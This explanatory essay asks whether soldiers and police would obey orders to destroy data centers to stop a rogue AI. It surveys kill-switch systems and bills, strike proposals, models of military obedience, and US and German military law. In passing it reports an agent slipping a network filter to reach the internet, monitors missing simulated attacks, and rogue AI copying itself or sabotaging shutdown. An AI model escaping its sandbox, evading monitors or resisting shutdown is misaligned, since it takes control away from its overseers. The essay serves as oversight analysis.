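# Whether soldiers and police would carry out orders to destroy civilian digital infrastructure

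## The argument that people can switch off a dangerous AI, and who would do it

The switch-off argument is a common reply to fears of an AI takeover, in which one or more AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs. The most capable AI models run mostly in data centers, which are buildings full of networked computers that depend on electricity, cooling and cables. An AI that controls only computers can't physically defend these buildings, while people can attack them with bolt cutters, guns and aircraft. On this view, people can always shut an AI down, however capable it becomes. Donald Trump, the US president, made a similar point about robots, saying that people "always have something to stop them", as quoted in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The usual answer, which Axios also gives, is that the strongest systems run across many machines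 at once, so no single switch turns them off.

That answer concerns the machines. There is also a difficulty about people, since aircraft and bolt cutters do nothing until somebody uses them. Spelled out, the argument needs five things to hold:

1. People recognize the threat in time.
2. They can locate the machines on which the AI runs.
3. Someone has the authority to order those machines stopped.
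4. The officials and officers between that person and the site pass the order on.
5. Someone at the site carries it out.

AI companies and legislators have worked mainly on how to detect a dangerous AI, how to locate it, and who has the authority to order it shut down. An order to destroy civilian digital infrastructure would then have to pass down a chain of command to soldiers and police, who might not carry it out. No government is known to have given its forces such an order to stop an AI, so the evidence on how they would respond is indirect.

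Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step in a story of AI catastrophe must be supported separately, because evidence for one step does not support the whole story. The same standard should apply to the claim that people can switch off a dangerous AI. The fact that a missile can destroy a data center does not show that a crew would fire it. Even an AI with "power only over computers" is less safe than that phrase suggests, because computers carry the news soldiers read and many of their orders.

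### The range of possible orders

"Switching off" an AI covers very different acts, and most of them would fall first to civilians.

| Order | Who would carry it out | When a government would need soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| A company halts its own jobs (runs of a model) | The company's engineers, or software acting for them | Never, if the halt works |
| Police seize a site under a warrant | Police officers, with technicians to disconnect the machines | If armed guards or crowds resist, or the police refuse |
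| Troops cut the power or cables to a site | Army engineers or other ground troops | From the start, though a utility's own staff could often do the same work |
| Aircraft bomb a building | Air crews or drone operators, and the staff who select the target | From the start |
| A government shuts down a national network | Staff of telecom companies and grid operators | If those staff refuse, or to occupy exchanges and substations |

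Methods of switching off an AI that do more harm to the public do not always require more soldiers. A few dozen compliant network engineers might carry out a national shutdown without any soldiers, even though it would cut off hospitals, banks and households. Bombing one remote building would do far less harm to bystanders but would depend on military personnel throughout.

### What AI companies can already stop

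OpenAI runs the most fully described shutdown system. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as a central system that tracks model workloads across the company's research machines and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), explains the steps. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time that job requests model output, the software that serves the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. OpenAI is trying to shorten the 35-second delay, which comes from a cache of recent permissions. If Control Room breaks down, or someone disables or tampers with it, every request that depends on it fails until service returns. The system covers all of the company's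 frontier research jobs, and there are separate arrangements for taking customer services offline.

In one case, stopping an AI agent was slow even though nobody disputed the threat or declined to act. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training environment that was meant to have no internet access found a gap in the network filter and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

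Detection also has gaps. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested its automated monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 40 simulated attacks with ten trials each. According to Axios, the monitoring caught only eight of the attacks in all ten trials and never caught 20 of them. Other designs cut off the resources an agent uses. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells a switch that blocks an agent's credentials. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a chip that would run only with a valid license. If such a chip worked, a government could stop machines without sending anyone to the site.

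All these tools work only on machines or accounts that the people using them control. A rogue AI, meaning one that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and outside their control, might have copied itself to computers that its developer does not own. For example, Control Room can refuse output to a job on OpenAI's research machines, but it cannot affect a copy on a rented server abroad.

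### Who could order a company to stop

In the United States, "no law guarantees" that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down, a supporter of new legislation said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the legislation in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to keep a working way to shut their models down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order its use after a "covered incident". Such incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct by an AI that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage, and any loss of control.

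The bill leaves it to the company to switch off the model. The company must confirm that it has obeyed, and the department then verifies this through an audit, remote data or an on-site inspection. The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stands in the meantime. Disobeying would cost the company up to $20 million a day, and the Attorney General could sue. Soldiers and police have no part in this process. The company must also preserve the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so people could later study the shutdown and perhaps reverse it, which bombing would not allow.

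The bill was still in committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and only if an operator offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It would also exempt structured testing. The incident that preceded the bill, a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by an agent built on OpenAI models, began in such a test and involved an unreleased model.

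Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would instead leave the switch with the companies, as Stan notes. California's governor told state officials in September 2026 to advance a kill switch for frontier models. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of Britain's House of Lords called for emergency shutdown powers the same month. As a last resort, those powers could be used to shut down a whole data center, according to *Британия хочет красную кнопку для ИИ. В крайнем случае выключат целый дата-центр* (Antipov, 2026).

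A government would therefore turn to soldiers mainly when the ordinary routes had failed. The company might be unable to stop the system, or copies might be running on machines that no cooperative company controls. The site might be in a country that rejects the demand. Or the company's leaders might not believe that the system is dangerous, and might fight the order in court and in public. Soldiers would receive no order if everyone agreed about the threat and the owner could shut the system down, so people in or around the force would be more likely to dispute the legality, morality or factual basis of any order that was given.

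### Proposals to use force

The best-known call for force came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. In a March 2023 article for *Time*, he proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. "Rogue" here means that the data center breaks the ban, even if its AI has not escaped control or harmed anyone. An air crew given such an order would be attacking a building where, as far as they could see, nothing had yet gone wrong, quite possibly in a country at peace with their own.

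Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivalry between states could lead to strikes on data centers. They expect no great power to do nothing while another builds an AI that could dominate it or get out of control. Each would sabotage the other's project, and the threat of sabotage would deter both from building such an AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and call the acts of sabotage "maiming attacks". The attacks would escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil a training run, then to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, physical attacks on data centers, and finally wider hostilities.

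The three think physical attacks are "likely unnecessary" and want states to build up their means of cyberattack to avoid them. They also advise putting large data centers far from cities. Still, the threat of a physical attack has to be believable, and they argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. The 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centers showed that armed forces can hit such buildings. Cyberattacks would ease the problem of obedience, since a small team of specialists who volunteered for secret work could carry one out. But the plan concerns a rival's project abroad, so it is little guide to what troops would do if the data center were in their own country and belonged to a firm their families used every day.

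*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), by three researchers at Yudkowsky's institute, is the nearest thing to a technical plan for the emergency itself. It deals mostly with a planned, coordinated halt, and grades each tool for readiness. Controls at the level of the data center, such as kill switches for chips, get a high grade, while controls built into the chips themselves get a low one. An appendix covers emergency shutdown, where the first task is to find the hardware, for instance by tracing an IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. If the AI has reached only a few data centers, the paper describes shutting it down as "relatively technically straightforward".

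If a dangerous AI has spread to personal computers or a network of hijacked machines, finding it could be effectively impossible, and Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could shut it down. They suggest research into cutting parts of the electrical grid, weapons that disable electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and pervasive cyberweapons. The think tank RAND has also studied measures of this kind. Stopping an AI that has copied itself across many sites means stopping every copy, because any remaining copy can spread again. Each additional site requires at least one more order that someone must pass on and someone else must carry out, which lowers the chance that all of them succeed.

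They address human cooperation once in their list, when they recommend publicity campaigns to persuade people not to help a rogue AI. This concedes that some people might help it, but they do not extend the worry to the people who would shut it down. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise treat each state in their account of deterrence as a single actor that decides to maim and then does so. That simplification is reasonable for a first sketch of strategy, but it takes for granted the two steps that depend on soldiers.

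### Forms of obedience and disobedience

Soldiers who dislike an order have options other than obeying or refusing it. Suppose a government orders two battalions to cut the power to a data center, which has two supply lines and backup generators.

- Obedience is carrying out the order as given. The battalions cut both lines and disable the generators that night.
- Shirking is appearing to comply while delaying, doing less than ordered or doing it badly. A battalion arrives a day late, cuts its line and reports success, having left the generators running.
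- Refusal is openly declining to carry out an order. A battalion's commander tells headquarters that the troops will stay in barracks.
- Defection is leaving the side of the leader who gave the order and backing that leader's opponents. A battalion drives to the data center and guards it on behalf of a rival government.
- A split is a division in which some units obey and others refuse or change sides. One battalion cuts its line while the other blocks the road to the second.

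Only the first of these outcomes turns the machines off. Shirking may be the most dangerous of the rest in the short run, because headquarters believes the job is done while a data center with one working power supply keeps running. After a refusal, the government at least knows it has to send someone else. After a defection or a split, whoever it sends may have to fight other soldiers to reach the building.

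## Models of why soldiers obey, stall or refuse

Social scientists explain military disobedience mainly in two ways. In the first, a force weighs what it gains by disobeying against the risk of punishment. In the second, each soldier tries to guess what the others will do, because a government can jail one refuser but not half its army. Both models assume that soldiers calculate, so they leave out the tendency to defer to authority that Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments measured. Neither model was designed to explain how soldiers respond to orders to destroy machines.

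### The risk of punishment

Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, set out the best-known version of the gamble in *Armed Servants* (2003). He adapted a model from economics in which a principal, such as an employer, relies on an agent, such as an employee, whose work the principal can't fully watch. In Feaver's version, civilian leaders are the principal and the armed forces are the agent. *Agency Theory*, an assessment of the model for African democracies, explains that a force is "shirking" in Feaver's sense when it pursues its own goals instead of its leaders' goals, however hard it works. Feaver also counts open refusal as shirking, but the model is most useful for hidden disobedience, since nobody needs to detect a refusal that a commander announces.

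Written as an inequality, the idea is that a force shirks when:

gain from shirking > chance that leaders catch and punish it × size of the punishment

Suppose a battalion values avoiding the job at 3 units and would lose 10 units if punished. It shirks if the chance that leaders will catch and punish it is below 30%. If leaders detect half of all shirking and punish half of what they detect, that chance is 25%, so the battalion shirks.

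Economists often assume that punishment follows automatically once the principal detects shirking. Feaver drops that assumption because armies have sometimes responded to attempted punishment by staging a coup. In his view, leaders can punish a force only if it is willing to accept punishment, which he thinks is true of forces in the United States and other advanced democracies. A contested order would strain that willingness even there. Wood (2026), in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, draws on the economist Gordon Tullock to point out that agents with several principals have more freedom, because one may reward what another would punish. A general who stalls on an order to bomb a data center might expect the legislature, a court or the next president to approve.

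Armed forces in Feaver's model care about the policy itself, their autonomy and their honor. Honor mostly favors obedience, since soldiers take pride in submitting to elected leaders. Feaver thinks they should obey even bad orders, because "in a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong". By that standard, a force should destroy a data center even if its officers think the president has misjudged the AI. The inequality shows how a force could fail to meet that standard.

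### What leaders could check

The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* describes a model in which closer monitoring costs more, so leaders tend to do less of it and the force is less likely to be caught shirking. How much this matters depends on the job. Wood, drawing on Tullock, says physical work is easier to check than mental work. You can see at a glance whether someone has changed a tire, but not how much effort went into a war plan.

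The result of bombing a building is mostly easy to check, because leaders could see in a satellite photograph that the roof had gone. They would find it much harder to tell whether the building held the machines running the AI, or whether a backup power line still worked. They might not know whether the unit had waited six hours for no good reason while the AI copied itself elsewhere. Wood notes that leaders often judge a force by comparing it with another that does the same job, but no force has done this job, so they have no normal time or result to compare with.

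A reluctant force can also shirk before it receives the order. Officers who want to avoid a mission have an incentive to exaggerate what it would require. A general could tell the president that seizing a data center would take three weeks and lead to two hundred deaths, and few civilians could dispute the estimate. Better surveillance of operations may push more of the resistance into this stage, because live video might catch a battalion that left the generators running but would not expose an inflated estimate. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, expected that as presidents became able to watch operations more closely, commanders would bargain more over the resources a president commits.

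Feaver lists several ways for leaders to keep control, but few suit an emergency. Choosing officers who share the leaders' views takes years. Journalists and think tanks, which he calls "fire alarms" because they alert leaders to trouble, would not know about a secret strike until it was over. Leaders can still write the order well. *More Is Not Always Better* (Harnly, 2021) uses four properties that leave a force less discretion: the instruction is specific, takes effect at once, will last and is enforceable. To be specific, an order to "stop the AI" would have to say something like "Cut both supply lines and disable all six generators by 3 a.m., and photograph each one." A reluctant commander has a reason to wait if the order may not last, for example because a court could suspend it by morning.

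Each service is also more likely to do what it already prefers when its orders are vague. *Principled Agents* (2017) attributes such differences between services to their cultures. In Wood's example, American leaders told the Air Force to plan bombing that would slow a Soviet advance across Europe, but it planned strategic bombing inside the Soviet Union, the mission it preferred.

Harnly studied three disputes involving the Air Force (the proposed retirement of the A-10 attack plane, the end of the ban on women flying in combat, and the creation of the Space Force) and found that disagreement between leaders did not reliably give it more freedom. Most scholars of the subject have thought that such disagreement frees soldiers to do as they please. In the A-10 case, the president and the Air Force both wanted to retire the plane, but Congress controlled the money and specifically banned it.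 These were slow fights over budgets and organization, and in the A-10 dispute it was legally clear who had the final say. In an emergency over an AI it might not be clear, and then the older view is more plausible.

### Refusal as a coordination problem

A coordination problem is a situation in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh used the idea to explain why some coups succeed, drawing on 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He rejected the views that the stronger side wins, as in a battle, or that the more popular side wins, as in an election. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their politics had little to do with whom they supported.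 They joined the side they thought would win, for their own sake and their soldiers'.

Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won, which Singh calls "making a fact". The announcement works best if it creates common knowledge, meaning that each officer hears it, knows that the others have heard it, and knows that they know this too. A false claim of victory can become true if enough officers act on it.

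In *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame*, Dragu and Lupu apply the same reasoning in a game-theoretic model where a leader orders security agents to repress opponents. Once dissent has grown strong enough, repression depends on whether the agents coordinate, and an agent who expects the others to disobey will disobey too. They call this the "logic of expectations" and distinguish it from fear of punishment and from moral or professional norms. They find that it has the most potential to restrain leaders in regimes between democracy and dictatorship.

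In their model, leaders who expect disobedience are less likely to give the order. A government might leave a dangerous data center running because its generals had hinted that the troops would not obey, and no refusal would be recorded. The historical evidence is therefore skewed toward orders that leaders expected soldiers to obey.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a government orders a battalion of 500 soldiers to destroy a data center. Each soldier scores the options on a scale where higher is worse. Obeying scores 3 on moral grounds, because of the harm they think it would do. Refusing scores 10, because of prison time and a lost career, unless at least 40% of the battalion (200 soldiers) refuse. In that case the government can't punish them all, and refusing scores 0.

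Let *p* be the soldier's own estimate of the chance that refusals will reach 40%. The expected loss from refusing is then 10 × (1 − *p*). The soldier refuses only if this is less than 3, which requires *p* to be above 70%. A soldier who puts the chance at 60% faces an expected loss of 4 from refusing, and so obeys despite disliking the order and thinking that the refusers will probably go unpunished.

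If all 500 soldiers face these costs, the battalion could settle into either of two outcomes. Everyone obeys if they all expect obedience, which puts *p* close to zero, and everyone refuses if they all expect a mass refusal, which puts *p* close to 100%. The soldiers' private opinions of the order are the same in both cases, so even a perfect survey of those opinions could not show which would happen.

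Now suppose that the government is united at first, and a typical soldier puts *p* at 20%. Refusing has an expected cost of 8, so the soldier plans to obey. That evening the defense minister resigns on live television and calls the threat a false alarm, and the head of the legislature agrees. The soldier may not believe either of them, but the whole battalion was watching, and everyone in it knows that. The soldier raises *p* to 75%, which lowers the expected cost of refusing to 2.5, and decides to refuse. If each soldier had received the same message in a private letter, the effect would have been weaker, because none of them would know whether the others had read it.

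The quarrel could change the other numbers as well. A minister who calls the order wrong may raise the moral cost of obeying. If the minister's side might take power and pardon the refusers, the expected punishment falls. In general, a soldier refuses when *p* is above 1 − (moral cost ÷ punishment), which gives these thresholds:

| What soldiers believe | Moral cost of obeying | Cost of refusing if too few join | Soldier refuses if *p* is above |
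|---|---|---|---|
| The order is distasteful, and leaders agree on it | 3 | 10 | 70% |
| The AI is about to do great harm | 1 | 10 | 90% |
| The threat may be a false alarm | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Rival leaders may pardon refusers | 3 | 5 | 40% |

A soldier who is sure that the AI will kill people may see nothing morally wrong with obeying, and will then obey regardless of what other soldiers do. So convincing soldiers of the danger can matter as much to the government as threatening them.

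Now suppose a soldier can also shirk by pretending to comply, with only a 20% chance of being caught and receiving the full penalty of 10. The expected penalty for shirking is then 2, which makes it a better choice than obeying, and better than refusing unless *p* is above 80%. Where shirking is hard to detect, a government might therefore see hardly any open refusals and still find that its orders had little effect.

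A government faces a difficult choice over how to handle the first soldiers who refuse. Jehiel and Leduc (2026), in *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests*, model protesters who join a movement one by one until there are so many that punishment no longer deters them. The government has a reason to put off repression for as long as the threat of it still works. If people can't see how large the protest is, the government may wait even longer to avoid revealing its size, and the protest may grow too large to deter. The model is about protesters, but the same problem applies to soldiers. If 50 of 500 soldiers refuse, a government that quietly transfers them avoids drawing the attention of the other 450, but may not notice when the number of refusers passes 200.

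Critics have found gaps in Singh's work that also affect the example. Orbach objects that seven of the eight coups or attempts Singh studied closely took place in Ghana, and that his data begin only in 1950. He also thinks Singh was wrong to dismiss ideology, since soldiers' convictions limit what they will believe about one another. In July 1944, German plotters' assurances that the army was with them lost credibility once officers knew that Hitler was alive. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points to a coup in Singh's study that failed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters, a case in which loyalty seems to have mattered more than messaging.

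Modern communications make it harder to control what soldiers expect of each other. The 2016 coup plotters in Turkey seized a major television station, but the president still reached the public through an aide's phone. Soldiers ordered to destroy a data center would probably hear conflicting accounts of what other units were doing. If the order was to shut down a national network, obeying might also cut them off from that news, and those who had not yet acted would have to rely on what they already expected of each other.

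### The arithmetic of execution

An order passes through many people, and small chances of failure at each step add up. Tullock imagined a ten-level organization in which agents obey 90% of their superiors' orders. Staff at the bottom carry out the leader's wishes only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). His example describes an organization's daily business, though, and officers would presumably watch one urgent order from the president more closely.

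The following numbers are also illustrative, since nobody knows the real probabilities. Suppose an order to destroy a data center passes through six people, each of whom complies with probability 0.95. If their decisions are independent, the order succeeds with probability 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If the AI has spread to ten sites, each with its own chain of six people, and all ten must be destroyed, the chance of complete success is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%.

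A government that needs to destroy only one site is in a much better position, because it can replace units that refuse. If it can try four units in turn and each has a 50% chance of obeying, the chance that all four refuse is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so the government succeeds about 94% of the time. Differing interests within the forces can also help it. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended sending another 90,000 servicemen to Vietnam, more than President Johnson wanted to send, the head of the Marine Corps broke ranks and offered a plan for 5,000 Marines, which Johnson adopted. A president who met reluctance in one service might likewise find another that was eager to please.

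These figures depend heavily on independence, and people who receive the same contested order are unlikely to decide independently. They watch the same news and face the same penalties. In the extreme case they all make the same choice:

| Task | Chance of success if decisions are independent | Chance of success if everyone decides alike |
|---|---|---|
| One site, a chain of six people, each complying with probability 0.95 | 74% | 95% |
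| Ten sites, all needed, each with its own chain of six | 5% | 95% |
| One site, four units tried in turn, each obeying with probability 0.5 | 94% | 50% |

Correlation thus makes long chains more reliable and substitute units less useful. Even partial correlation has a large effect. Suppose each unit obeys with probability 0.9 on half of all occasions and 0.1 on the other half. Each unit still obeys half the time on average, but trying four in turn succeeds about 67% of the time, compared with 94% if the units decided independently.

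The improvement for chains could mislead a government. Suppose the country's leaders agree nine times out of ten and everyone complies, but one time in ten they disagree and each person complies with probability 0.5. The average is still 0.95, and the plan to destroy ten sites now succeeds about 90% of the time. Almost all of that success comes when the leaders agree. When they disagree, even a single chain of six people succeeds less than 2% of the time. A compliance rate that a government measured in drills would be little help in predicting what happens then.

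Each refusal may also encourage the next. If four units each have a 0.5 chance of obeying, the chance that at least one obeys is 94%. If news of each refusal lowers the next unit's chance to 0.4, then 0.3 and 0.2, that figure falls to about 83%. Trying substitutes also takes time. If each attempt takes six hours, the last unit starts 18 hours after the first, which gives an AI that can copy itself most of a day to do so. And the government can only substitute for people below the point where the chain of command branches. If a defense minister and a senior general must both approve the order, trying another battalion doesn't help when the general delays it.

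### Ties, patrons and rival forces

In *Securing the State*, Kelley (2018) groups the usual explanations of how armies respond to orders to repress their own people into three kinds. Armies may protect their own interests, such as money and political power, avoid whatever would divide them, or act on their personal and ideological ties to the ruler. Each explanation can be used, with some guesswork, to predict which units are likely to obey an order to destroy a data center.

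Ethnic and religious ties matter most when soldiers must act against people rather than equipment. Pion-Berlin writes in *Military Dissent and Protest* that commanders are more reluctant to use force against protesters whose background closely matches their own, and may see protesters as enemies when their backgrounds differ widely. On this account, soldiers would have little trouble bombing an empty building abroad, but more trouble clearing a site that their own community staffs, guards or depends on for work.

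Other attachments could have the same effect on a loyal officer. In *Rogues, degenerates, and heroes*, Hundman and Parkinson (2019) studied in depth two experienced officers who disobeyed, one in China's army in the 1880s and one in the Palestine Liberation Organization, and checked their theory against ten further cases. They argue that disobedience becomes possible when an officer with a formal role in the hierarchy receives an explicit order that also bears on another of his roles, such as parent, comrade or native of the region. An example would be a colonel ordered to destroy a data center whose servers support the hospital treating his daughter. Cases like this are hard for a government to foresee because the officer's record shows nothing unusual.

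Feaver's model treats conscripts as another kind of fire alarm, since they can alert outsiders to what an army is doing. That would help leaders catch shirking, but it would also make an operation harder to keep secret. Conscripts also bring the public's opinions into the barracks. If the public relied on the AI and doubted the threat, a conscript force would probably be more inclined to refuse than a professional one. The effect would be small for a missile strike, because specialists would do most of the work.

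Soldiers who owe their position to a patron are more likely to obey orders that come from that patron. Tullock called subordinates who owe their position entirely to a leader "courtiers", and those with expertise or support of their own "barons". Wood argues that the heads of the American services look like courtiers, because the president appoints them, but act more like barons, because they are hard to replace. Courtiers would be more likely than barons to attack a data center on command. But if two patrons disagreed about the AI, the force would probably split, with clients following their own patrons. An army that profited from the data center, or relied on it for its own work, would have an interest in leaving it alone.

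Some governments keep rival security forces so that one can stop a coup by another. Earlier research linked this practice, known as counterbalancing, to more defection during uprisings, because it breeds resentment and makes oversight harder. Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, distinguished it from dividing forces so that each can specialize in a task. In his statistical analysis, specialization went with less defection. Rival forces would give a government more substitutes for a unit that refused to destroy a data center, but one force might also guard the center against another. If Dworschak's finding also applies to attacks on digital infrastructure, a specialized unit of engineers or hackers would be the safer choice for the government.

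Kelley thinks these explanations are incomplete. In her theory, a modern army that receives an order to repress puts its everyday interests aside and asks whether repression would make the state more secure. By this reasoning, officers ordered to destroy an AI would decide according to whether they thought the system or the loss of the data center was the greater danger to the country, whatever they thought of the president. But soldiers would have little means of judging this for themselves. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025), for example, models local officials whose advantages over the central government make them more effective but also give them the opportunity to defy orders. With an AI, the engineers who ran it would probably know the most, and both the government and its troops would depend on what those engineers told them.

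### From repressing people to destroying property

Most of these models come from coups and uprisings, so they may not apply to the destruction of digital infrastructure. Feaver's applies most easily, because it concerns any task that a force might prefer to avoid. The coordination models are better suited to an order that needs hundreds of soldiers, each watching the others, than to a missile launch by a handful of people. In a team of five, 40% is two people, who can ask each other. A crew can also lack safety in numbers if nobody outside the room knows about the order.

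Dragu and Lupu's logic applies when dissent is already powerful. Without a mass movement in defense of the data center, refusers might have nobody to side with, and the ordinary threat of punishment would keep most soldiers obedient. A public split among leaders could replace the movement by giving refusers a side to join and some prospect of a pardon. The coordination model is therefore a better guide to contested orders than to orders the whole government supports.

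Soldiers would probably have fewer moral objections to destroying machines than to shooting people. Soldiers who fire on a crowd see the people they hit, but those who cut a power line at night don't see the people harmed later in hospitals and homes. This should make obedience more common than in the uprisings on which the theories are based. Other reasons for reluctance might still apply. Pion-Berlin finds that armies dislike police work, resent leaders who use them for partisan ends, and hesitate when they could face prosecution. An order to seize a local company's data center during a political fight could provoke all three reactions, while a strike on a foreign data center would seem much more like the job soldiers signed up for.

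Pion-Berlin and a co-author found that commanders in Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru complied conditionally, deploying as ordered but letting the police take the front line and keeping their own troops on the perimeter. Against protesters, such restraint can save lives and still give the government some of the order it wanted. It may achieve nothing against an AI, because a cordon around a data center leaves the machines running.

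Police might not behave as soldiers do. Kelley warns against treating them alike, because they have different responsibilities and see their work differently, and because police handle most domestic unrest. An army might find it degrading to seize a building under a warrant, but a police force probably would not, since such work is an ordinary part of its job. But police officers usually live among the people who would lose service. Theories of military loyalty were also not written to explain how police would act.

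## What the law tells soldiers and police about such an order

Military law sets the punishments that soldiers weigh when they consider disobeying. It also gives each soldier reason to expect the others to obey, because armed forces generally treat an order as lawful until a court finds otherwise. About 45% of the world's roughly 12,000 data centers are in the United States (Moffet and Travers, *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, 2026), so American law would govern many orders to destroy them.

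### The duty to obey

American soldiers are required to obey only lawful orders. Article 90 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code of the US armed forces, makes it a crime to willfully disobey a lawful command from a superior commissioned officer. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a guide for lawyers who advise service members, lists the maximum penalties as a dishonorable discharge, loss of all pay and five years' confinement in peacetime, and death in wartime. Article 92 covers failure to obey other lawful orders. The maximum confinement is two years for general orders and six months for most others.

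The Manual for Courts-Martial, which contains the rules for military trials, allows a court to infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful. A soldier disobeys such an order "at the subordinate's peril", and a military judge decides later whether it was lawful. The inference does not cover a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one that any ordinary person would recognize as illegal. The manual's term is "patently illegal", and its example is an order to commit a crime.

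The same idea limits the defense of following orders, which fails if the soldier knew the orders were unlawful or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. It failed for William Calley, the lieutenant convicted over the My Lai massacre in Vietnam. According to War on the Rocks, the court found that even the most ignorant soldier there would have known it was illegal to slaughter defenseless civilians.

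Together these rules favor obedience:

| The order turns out to be | A soldier who obeys | A soldier who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Commits no crime | Is guilty of disobedience |
| Unlawful, but not plainly so | Has a defense, unless the soldier knew | Is not guilty, but may have to prove the point at trial |
| Manifestly unlawful | Has no defense for any crime committed | Is not guilty |

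Suppose a lieutenant thinks there is an 80% chance that a judge would find an order illegal. Refusing carries a 20% risk of conviction, while obeying carries very little, because the lieutenant suspects that the order is illegal but does not know it.

The law also punishes shirking much less severely than refusal. Doing a job in a "culpably inefficient manner" carries up to three months' confinement and willful dereliction of duty up to six, although the maximums rise to 18 months and two years respectively if the offense causes death or grievous injury. A prosecutor might still bring the more serious charge under Article 90 against a battalion commander who left the generators running on purpose, but intent would be hard to prove. The worked example with 500 soldiers used the same penalty for refusing and shirking, so shirking would look even more attractive with the actual American maximums.

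Refusing as a group is legally more dangerous than refusing alone. Soldiers who refuse orders together, intending to override lawful military authority, commit mutiny, for which a court can impose the death penalty even in peacetime. Those who fail to report a mutiny they know about face the same maximum penalty. Large numbers may protect refusers in practice, but the first few soldiers to discuss a joint refusal take a much greater legal risk than one who quietly refuses alone.

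### How German law differs

German soldiers also have to obey completely and at once, and can go to prison for up to three years if they openly defy an order or persist in refusing after a superior repeats it. But German law divides unlawful orders more finely. Bundeswehr's *Befehl und Gehorsam*, a set of training slides from the German army, sorts them by what the soldier should do:

- Soldiers must obey an order that breaks a regulation, or a law whose violation is not a crime. The slides give the rule as "obey first, then complain".
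- Soldiers may refuse an order that serves no official purpose, violates human dignity or makes unreasonable demands of them.
- Soldiers must refuse an order that would involve a crime or a serious breach of international law.

The slides also cover orders that might lead to a crime. If a troop leader orders a driver through a red light, the driver must obey if a fatal accident is only a remote possibility, but must not obey if one is likely. A German soldier who is ordered to cut the power to a data center and knows that a hospital relies on it could apply the same reasoning to the risk that patients would die.

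Destroying someone else's property without legal authority is normally a crime, so a German soldier would have to refuse an order to do so unless the government had that authority. But a soldier who obeys is guilty only if he knew the act was criminal or if that was obvious, so in practice German law differs less from American law than it appears to.

The systems differ more sharply over conscience. Under the American manual, a soldier's conscience, religion or personal philosophy cannot excuse disobeying a lawful order. In 2005 Germany's Federal Administrative Court acquitted a major who had refused to help develop military software because it might be used in the Iraq war. According to Schultz's *Was the War on Iraq Illegal?*, a lower court had demoted him to captain. The higher court asked whether his decision of conscience was serious, deep and binding on him, but not whether it was right.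 On that reasoning, a German officer who sincerely believed that destroying an AI was wrong might have a defense even if the belief was mistaken. But a court might be less tolerant of an officer who refused an order during an emergency than of one who refused to work on software.

### An order to destroy a data center at home

Suppose an American colonel receives an order at 9 p.m. that cites a presidential proclamation of emergency: "Clear the staff from the data center on Route 7 and destroy its servers by 3 a.m." In *68 M.J. 316* (2010), the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, the highest American military court, listed the essential attributes of a lawful order: it must come from someone with legal authority, direct a specific act, and relate to a military duty. The colonel's order is specific and comes through the chain of command. Whether it relates to a military duty depends on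 whether the president may use troops in this way, which constitutional lawyers would argue about for months.

The order is therefore probably not manifestly unlawful. Blowing up a company's servers would be a crime if the colonel did it on his own initiative, but the cited power might make it legal, and he has no quick way to tell. Maurer (2026), in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, considers an order to a drone operator to kill suspected drug smugglers on a boat. He finds nothing in the manual's description of a lawful order that would make this one unlawful, let alone plainly so. An order to destroy an empty building should be easier to accept.

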